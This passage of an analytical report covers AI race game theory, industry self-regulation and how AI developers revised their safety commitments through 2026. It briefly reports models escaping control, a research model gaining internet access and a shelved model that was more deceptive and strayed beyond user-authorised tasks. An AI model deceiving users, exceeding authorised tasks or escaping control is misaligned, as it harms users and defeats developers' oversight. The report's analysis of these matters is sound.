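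A regulator that can punish a particular company gives that company its own reason to follow the rules. This may be why the head of the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill said that a version of INPO for drilling companies, which the commission considered recommending, would have to come on top of strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). The penalty does not have to come from the state, however, since certificate authorities obey browser makers without such a regulator.

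Small industries may also find it easier to cooperate. INPO has 27 full members, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, while Responsible Care had about 160. A large company may even comply alone. If a company in the six-firm example gained 4 from its own measure instead of 1, it would adopt the measure whatever the others did. King and Lenox suggest that Du Pont was in roughly this position in the chemical industry. But its presence did not make other members improve faster. An industry's size may also matter less than how many companies can punish a breach. Dozens of certificate authorities follow common rules because a handful of browser makers enforce them.

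Voluntary rules seem to work only when somebody who can punish a breach can see it. The US government published chemical companies' emissions, and websites can see in their own records when a declared crawler ignores robots.txt, but neither kind of visibility was enough to enforce the rules. INPO, by contrast, succeeded with confidential grades. King and Lenox similarly suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders".

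These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and the two that lasted share several advantages. Nuclear operators, for instance, had a strong regulator, shared insurance and limited competition, so the comparison can't show how INPO would have done without any one of them.

### The cost of a breach and the power to exclude

Whether a voluntary rule enforces itself depends partly on whom a breach harms. If it harms the violator, the rule largely enforces itself, as when machines reject a bank card that doesn't follow the standard. If it harms other members, as a nuclear accident does, they have a reason to watch each other. If it mainly harms outsiders, as when a website ignores a privacy request, members have little reason to act unless somebody makes them.

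Enforcement also depends on whether anyone can deny a violator something it needs. A nuclear plant needs insurance and a licence, and a certificate authority needs browsers to trust it. Chemical companies suffered from each other's accidents too, but their association never expelled a member, and an expelled company could have gone on selling chemicals.

An outsider can look for both features before a breach. Accident records, insurance contracts and liability laws help show who would bear the losses. Membership rules show whether expulsion is possible, and past cases show whether it is likely. An outsider can also consider how much exclusion would hurt the party imposing it, since even Google took more than a year to remove Symantec.

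## When competing AI developers would hold back without a regulator

When a chemical company skips a safety measure, it saves money and other people bear most of the harm. An AI developer may have more reason to be careful, because some of the accidents that researchers fear, such as losing control of a very capable system, could ruin the developer along with everyone else. Economists and others have used simple models to ask whether this shared danger could make competing developers slow down without a regulator.

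### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that cuts its safety from 0.8 to 0.6 raises its score by 0.2, but if it wins, the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 40 per cent.

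Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *seε*/*μ*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*, the added risk multiplied by the team's original chance of winning. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or teams choose full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Teams take less care when they have more rivals, because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by adding risk.

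The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the second-place team. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5. If its lead is only 0.1, it chooses 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

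However, extra teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

In this model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the others do. A team can use information about a rival only to judge how much risk it needs to take to win. In a race that lasts for years, it could also use that information to check whether the rival had kept a promise to slow down.

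### What makes cooperation more likely

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked why drug companies do not compete by neglecting safety, even though they also gain from reaching the market early. They thought the most plausible reason was that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive to sell. These pressures may be weaker for AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on other people.

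In a simple model, two competing companies each choose whether to develop AI responsibly. A company gets *a* if both do, *b* if only it does, *c* if only its rival does, and *d* if neither does. If it thinks its rival will develop responsibly with probability *p*, it should do the same when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Suppose a company's payoff is 4 if it and its rival both cooperate (*a*), 0 if only the company cooperates (*b*), 3 if only the rival does (*c*) and 2 if neither does (*d*). The company will then cooperate only if it thinks its rival is more than 67 per cent likely to do the same. Four changes would each lower this threshold to 50 per cent: raising *a* to 5 ("shared upside"), raising *b* to 1 ("low exposure"), lowering *c* to 2 ("low advantage") or lowering *d* to 1 ("shared downside"). The fifth factor is trust, meaning a higher estimate of the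 chance that the rival will cooperate (*p*).

If *c* is 5, however, no amount of trust is enough in a single round, because a company does better by cheating even when it is certain its rival will cooperate. The chemical makers in the free-riding example faced the same problem, and repeated dealings can help in both cases.

Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together or disagree about the risks. A company can avoid a close race by giving up competing. In 2018 OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level general AI before OpenAI did.

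### Two firms and a moving safety level

The five factors do not establish how large a shared danger must be for competing developers to hold back without a regulator. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) addressed this question in September 2026, the month several heads of AI companies called for slower development.

In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. Meanwhile, safety research and public institutions improve, which raises the level of capability the world can handle safely. This safety level advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms' capabilities are at or below it. If either firm's capability goes above it, both firms face a hazard, or yearly rate of disaster, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Racing means developing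 at full speed, and pacing means holding capability back so safety can keep up.

A firm's profits rise at rate *α* with its own capability and fall at rate *β* with its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. They grow by *α* − *β* a year if both firms race and by *g*(*α* − *β*) if both pace.

Suppose the two firms start level with each other at the safety level, and each earns 1 a year. They discount future profits at a yearly rate *r*, and the hazard above the safety level is a constant, *λ*. If both pace forever, each firm's future profits are worth

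1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

If both race forever, they are worth

1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)),

because the risk of losing all future profits has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. If *α* − *β* is 0.10 and *g* is 0.5, profits grow by 10 per cent a year if the firms race and 5 per cent if they pace. Pacing is then at least as good for both firms if the hazard is at least 0.05 a year, or roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year. If racing added 20 percentage points to growth instead of 5, the hazard would have to be at least 0.20.

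### Why firms may race when both prefer to pace

A hazard above 0.05 does not guarantee that the firms will pace, because each controls only its own speed. Suppose the hazard is 0.10 and one firm is certain to race. If the other firm is level with it and slows down alone, it loses ground without reducing the danger, because the racing firm still pushes capability above the safety level.

A firm with a lead can slow to the safety level and remove the danger until its rival catches up. But its profit growth then falls by (1 − *g*)*α*, rather than (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because its rival keeps racing. If *α* is 0.30 and *β* is 0.20, the leader gives up 0.15 a year to avoid a hazard of 0.10, so it prefers to race.

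Fudenberg and Koh show that racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. An equilibrium here must hold from any position the race might reach. The table uses the same figures, with a discount rate of 15 per cent.

| Hazard per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
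| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4 | Only pacing |

Between 0.05 and 0.15, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Pacing can last if each firm threatens to race as soon as the other does. This threat is more credible than the chemical makers' threat to abandon their safety measures, because a firm whose rival is racing would want to race anyway.

Stronger rivalry widens this middle range. If *α* is 0.60 and *β* is 0.50, the lower cutoff is still 0.05, but the upper one rises from 0.15 to 0.30. Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs, because developers then give up less by pacing. With the original figures, a *g* of 0.8 would lower them to 0.02 and 0.06.

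Pacing may also fail if the firms start too late. Firms already above the safety level have to pause until safety catches up, and the hazard continues during the pause. With a hazard of 0.10 and the original figures, two equally capable firms would rather keep racing than pause for more than about 3.2 years. They would need a pause that long if their capability were about 1.6 years of full-speed development above the safety level.

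### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI developers often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag of *L* years, during which a rival cannot see what a firm has built. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms have the same top speed. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more profitable.

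The firms can tolerate a longer lag when the danger is greater. With the original figures and a hazard of 0.06, just above the lower cutoff, joint pacing can last if the lag is no longer than about a year. With a hazard of 0.10, it can last with a lag of almost six years, but stronger rivalry (*α* of 0.60 and *β* of 0.50) reduces this to less than two. Above the upper cutoff, joint pacing is possible with any lag, but so is joint racing, since neither of two level firms can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

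These calculations assume that a model creates no profit or risk until its release. The assumption about risk is doubtful because a developer could lose control of a system before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress.

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both remarks and studies a related problem, in which a firm that stops cannot start again and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, even though they would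 have stopped if they could see each other's actions immediately.

Trust also matters in this second model, because each firm suspects that its rival may be a reckless type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms always race. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or race forever. Faster news about a rival's behavior can make matters worse when trust is moderate, because a firm may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Once news is fast enough, stopping becomes stable again.

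Armstrong and colleagues find that information usually increases risk, whereas Fudenberg and Koh generally find that it helps. The main difference is that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they learn. Information is more likely to help a restraint agreement if it shows how fast a rival is moving and arrives in time for firms to respond.

### Experiments on AI races

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race of this kind. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. They could see each other's earlier choices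 and progress. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might lose everything. This risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

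With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each on average, while two who always chose Unsafe would average only 6.8. But a player could gain by choosing Unsafe just once. In a nine-round race, that carried only a 10 per cent risk and was enough to win the whole prize if the other player did not respond.

Participants often chose Unsafe in all three groups. The main planned comparison found no difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. People in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often. A separate test of participants' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices in the race.

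The opponent's previous choice was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, participants who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for first-round choices. This pattern did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe.

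The researchers had not planned these last analyses in advance, and they warn against reading them as proof of cause and effect. An Unsafe choice in the experiment also could not ruin the other player. The results fit the idea that people match a rival's risk-taking, but the experiment did not test whether a shared danger would restrain them.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports similar races between language models. The models differed in how they responded to risk and to their opponents, and the effect of a player's position did not change steadily as groups grew from three players to five. The models sometimes played differently when the same game was reworded, so these results are an uncertain guide to how companies would behave.

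### More than two developers

Fudenberg and Koh's main model has only two firms, but more than two companies train frontier models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) modelled a race with different numbers of developers, each choosing how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. In an illustrative case, the chance of catastrophe was 53 per cent with two developers, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Each developer considers only its own share of the danger it adds, and that share shrinks as the number of developers grows. Each also has more rivals from whom it might take the commercial prize when there are more developers.

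In the same model, a common rule on the pace of research would lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. If a single developer adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow down only partway, so the risk would fall much less.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Gan took the 75 per cent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it from data. To reach 6 per cent, developers would have to cut capability research from half their computing power to 0.06 per cent.

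Gan's developers also choose one pace at the start and keep it, so they cannot punish a rival that speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can, which may explain part of the difference between the two models. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit on how far firms will race also holds for larger groups if everyone immediately sees when a firm stops. Each firm then knows that the others will see it stop and have reason to follow. This requires good information about every developer, because one that keeps racing is enough to maintain the danger.

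Gan finds that if all developers published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings to themselves. Publication would also help foreign competitors, an effect the model leaves out.

### When the danger is not shared or not agreed

The risk of a shared catastrophe restrains a firm only if holding back makes the catastrophe less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines a race in which the winner takes most of the prize and all players bear the cost of a catastrophe equally. That cost then has no effect on each player's decision about whether to move first, however large the cost is.

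Suppose the first company to release a system gains 8, and the release has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which every company loses 100. Each company's expected loss is 10. If a rival is certain to release the system anyway, a company loses 2 on average by going first and 10 by waiting, so it goes first. If the loss in a disaster would be 1,000, it loses 92 on average by going first and 100 by waiting, so it still goes first. But if the rival would also wait, neither company loses anything, and both do better by holding back.

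Some disasters may also leave the developer in business. For example, if an AI system helped somebody carry out an attack, most of the harm could fall on other people. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, every disaster ends both firms' profits. If only half did, a total hazard of 0.08 a year would count as 0.04 for the firms, below the lower cutoff of 0.05. But Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about losses to society.

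The modeled firms also agree about the size of the hazard, but real developers may not. If one company puts it at 0.10 and another at 0.02, the second expects to earn more if both race than if both slow down. It then has no reason to accept a slower pace, and the first company's concern is not enough to sustain one.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) studies when a leading country would pause if its rival did. Suppose the leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning if both pause, racing alone would double its odds, and losing is worth nothing to it. If it thinks racing has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, it will pause when a disaster would be at least as bad as winning would be good. If it thinks the chance is 1 per cent, the disaster would have to be 19 times as bad. The model concerns countries, whose rivalry raises further problems, but the same calculation would apply to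 a company facing this choice.

### Common danger, few leaders and visible progress

Restraint without a regulator is more likely to last if the leading developers believe that the same disaster would ruin all of them. Outsiders can compare the developers' published risk estimates and check whether these include harm to the company itself. The estimate from the least worried leading developer is the most useful, because that company has the strongest reason to stop holding back. A company's public warnings are weaker evidence if it does not expect its rivals to slow down.

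The number of leaders is easier to observe, because an outsider can count the companies that could take the lead if the current leader paused for a few months. A company that is years behind poses little immediate threat to an agreement, although it may catch up during a long pause.

Without a regulator, competing developers will hold back only if rivals can see each other's internal progress soon enough to respond. If a company can gain a decisive lead before anyone else learns that it has stopped holding back, its rivals' threat to race in response will not deter it. An outsider can check how long developers use their most capable models before announcing them, and whether independent evaluators can examine those models during that time.

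## How AI developers have revised their safety commitments

AI developers that want to hold back can tell their rivals so in writing, and most of the leading developers have done so since July 2023. They have revised some of these commitments, and by late 2026 there were enough versions to compare.

### Promises to governments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The companies intended to keep these commitments until laws covered the same issues.

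At first the commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, such as GPT-4. A company whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could therefore improve it a good deal before the commitments applied. When a second group of companies signed, the White House changed the text to cover any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. This made the commitments stricter for companies behind the leaders, because coverage no longer depended on competitors' models.

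In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero.

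Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. The top six all signed in July 2023 and each scored at least 60 per cent, so the other ten can have averaged at most about 46 per cent. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off. But the top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers, so the date of signing may matter less than size or experience. Some of the later signers barely develop models, so a promise to protect model weights is less relevant to them.

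These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. A company that keeps its security arrangements private, which it may have good reasons to do, gets the same zero as a company with no security. A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed what a company did, since it may have published evidence of something it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

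In May 2024, 16 companies, nine of which had signed the White House commitments, made a stronger promise at a summit in Seoul. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and define the level of risk it considered intolerable. If it could not keep a model below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. Because each company set its own level, it could weaken its framework and still say it was keeping the Seoul promise.

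Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in the month of the deadline. OpenAI (2025) reported the same month that a board committee could delay a major release until the company had resolved any safety concerns. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted 13 organisations with a published framework by October 2025. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) were still urging two signers, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai (which had signed as Zhipu), to publish a full framework.

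### Clauses about competitors

A competitor clause in a safety framework lets a developer relax its safeguards because a rival has released a comparable model without them. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no such clause. The company added one in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. It reasoned that a rival's unguarded model would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

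OpenAI said that to use the clause, it would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed and publicly acknowledge any adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause almost at once.

Google DeepMind's first safety framework, in 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September but still described some safeguards as having little social value unless the whole industry used them. It also allowed itself to lower security for a model if it was no more capable than publicly available models with weaker protection.

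Under Meta's first framework, from February 2025, a model counts as critically dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model can already guide an attacker through every step of a cyberattack, a Meta model with the same ability might fall below the threshold, however dangerous it is, because it would not uniquely enable the attack. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this test. They counted at least six companies whose frameworks refer, openly or by implication, to competitors' models, with Microsoft's and Amazon's the vaguest.

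### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The only exception concerning rivals was an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would use it only after consulting governments.

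Anthropic broadened an exception to its safety requirements in October 2024 and kept it in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in a footnote to the paragraph on policy changes. If another developer was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements, because it would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. In the main text, Anthropic still committed to pausing training if a model became as capable as one that needed stronger security, until that security was ready.

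Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this arrangement on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. An appendix lists situations in which it will still delay, which involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The table compares how the two versions treat a model whose safeguards are not ready.

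| Situation | 2025 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| One close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic lowers its requirements | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell | Pause | Use its best judgement |

The change reversed the burden of proof. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to pause unless it had grounds to think that a rival was being careless. Under the 2026 policy, it has to delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that every close competitor is being careful. Strong evidence about every competitor gets harder to obtain as their number grows. If Anthropic has an 80 per cent chance of having it for any one company, and these chances are independent, it has a 41 per cent chance of having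 it for all of four competitors. The company accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

Under the new policy, if a rival introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a model. The company also promised to publish risk reports on its models every three to six months and seek outside review of some of them.

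One of the smaller, earlier revisions came on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic removed employees with privileged access to model weights from the list of attackers its security standard required it to stop. Anthropic argued that a person seeking help with a biological weapon was more likely to trick the model into answering than to get a stolen copy. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change eight days before it first applied its stronger safeguards to a new model and had to comply with the standard.

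### How relative standards ratchet

Developers often measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to some baseline. That makes sense when the baseline is a world without the model. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group in London, think a competitor's model is a much worse baseline. They point out that an airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator by arguing that a competitor's planes had killed more people.

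A company that relies on a competitor clause has to show that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards to match would add little to the total risk. Each of these claims is hard to prove. Anthropic could not be certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for stronger safeguards, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Some safeguards are confidential, and others are applied before release, so an outsider who only uses the model may not notice them.

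The total risk also depends on the kind of harm. A second unguarded model may give a terrorist little extra help if the terrorist already knows about the first, can easily switch to it and gains nothing by combining the two. Accidents harm more people as more people use unsafe models. The risk of losing control also grows with the number of models. If each model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of two will escape is almost 2 per cent.

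Suppose six companies each release a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, for a total risk of about 0.6 per cent. One company then cuts its safeguards, and its own risk rises to 0.5 per cent, which raises the total by 0.4 percentage points to about 1 per cent. If the other five use competitor clauses to match it, the total rises by another 2 percentage points to about 3 per cent.

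Risk can also grow when each developer allows only slightly more than the others. Suppose the riskiest model so far has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an accident, and each new release is allowed to carry up to 10 per cent more risk than the riskiest before it. If every release uses its full allowance, the first carries a risk of 0.11 per cent, the second 0.121 per cent and the tenth about 0.26 per cent, which is 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) the original risk. Together, the ten releases carry a risk of about 1.75 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if each had been held to a fixed limit of 0.1 per cent.

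OpenAI's promise to remain safer than the rival would stop this ratchet if the company could measure risk accurately. But if it thought a rival's model had a 0.15 per cent risk when the true figure was 0.1, it could release a model at 0.14 and believe it had kept its promise. That model would then be the new baseline for everyone else.

Anthropic's argument for taking rivals into account is worth considering. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one may lose the means to do safety research. But this supports staying in business more than it supports matching a rival's weakest safeguard. Williams and colleagues note that a company may also increase its legal liability by weakening protections against a danger it has already recognised, because it would struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

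### The Summer 2026 Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades AI developers about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Five of the companies also answered a survey. The reviewers chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

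It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line. Some had made their pledges conditional on what competitors did. One reviewer said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic came first with a C+, the same grade as in the previous edition, even though it had withdrawn one of its most important promises. The reviewers gave its safety framework a B−, the highest grade in that area. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D+.

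Mistral, which finished last, objected that the method penalises developers that publish their model weights. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that its customers can add the controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The article also notes that several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. These are good reasons to be cautious about the grades. The finding on pause pledges depends less on the reviewers' opinions because, at least for Anthropic, anyone can compare the published versions.

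Anthropic defends its new promises as more honest. It had always been able to revise its policy, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. But a company can pause without any policy, and the earlier promise was valuable because it limited the company's freedom to continue.

### Was competition the cause?

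Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for its February revision: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company alone could not meet the highest safety requirements. As an example of the third, it cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was not yet possible. The policy describes the change as a response to "a collective action problem". Other companies gave less explanation for their revisions.

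Anthropic had difficulty measuring the risk from its models. They had begun to pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and newer models are available by the time such studies finish. Some of Anthropic's earlier revisions had similar causes and little to do with rivals. In 2024 it extended the interval between full tests from three months to six, partly because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

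Uncertain measurements can explain why thresholds became vaguer, but competition better explains terms that depend on rivals, such as a duty to delay that ends when a company loses its lead. Uncertainty alone does not explain such terms, because a developer that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

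Government pressure is harder to separate from competition. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of the company's models and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Anthropic resisted this pressure at about the time it weakened its promise to pause, so fear of the government seems an unlikely reason for the revision.

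Anthropic complained of government inaction. It had hoped that governments would respond to models reaching its thresholds by requiring similar safeguards from every developer. This explanation also depends on competition, because without such rules a careful company remains exposed to careless competitors. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had helped create the race by stalling regulation for years.

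Developers could also have relaxed their promises because they had become less worried. Anthropic lowered one requirement in 2024 for roughly this reason. It had treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them. But companies' public warnings about the larger dangers became more urgent as they weakened their promises. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the terms about competitors.

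The promises left after these revisions also suggest that competition influenced the changes. Anthropic weakened its duty to delay, under which it could lose a lead, but added reports and goals that it could pursue without slowing down. It has met some of these goals, although they are not binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards in October, almost three months early.

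Competition had this effect without causing an actual crisis. Anthropic wrote that no careful developer had yet had to pause while others pressed on, but it thought this likely enough to prepare for. It is still hard to tell how much developers acted from fear of losing business and how much from a belief that restraint by one company would be useless. Williams and colleagues observe that none of the frameworks openly gives competitive disadvantage as a reason. A company concerned only with total risk would have no reason to relax safeguards against accidents whose risk grows with its own number of users, so its decisions about those safeguards would reveal more about its motives than its explanations would.

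### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice within two months in 2026, which shows that competition does not always override restraint. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November, along with stricter requirements that it said were slowing its releases.

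OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

These decisions are evidence against the idea that a developer will hold back only if its rivals do. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company also had its own reasons to act, since a model that deceives its users is a worse product, and one that escapes a test environment can embarrass its developer or expose it to legal claims. A capability threshold for biological weapons is harder to honor, because it may require a company to withhold a model that works well and that customers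 want.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model to improve its safeguards, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described it as a pause in general release. Delaying a release does not in itself stop a company from using a model internally or training the next one.

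*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, and a six-week pause is short, but the rise suggests that markets do not always punish caution. If customers and investors reward a reputation for safety, a developer may be able to show more restraint than its policy requires without losing their support.

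Both companies chose to pause when they could probably have found a reason to continue. Such pauses reduce risk while they last, but they are less useful as a basis for cooperation because a rival can't know in advance when the next one will come, how long it will last or what would end it.

### Calls to slow down together

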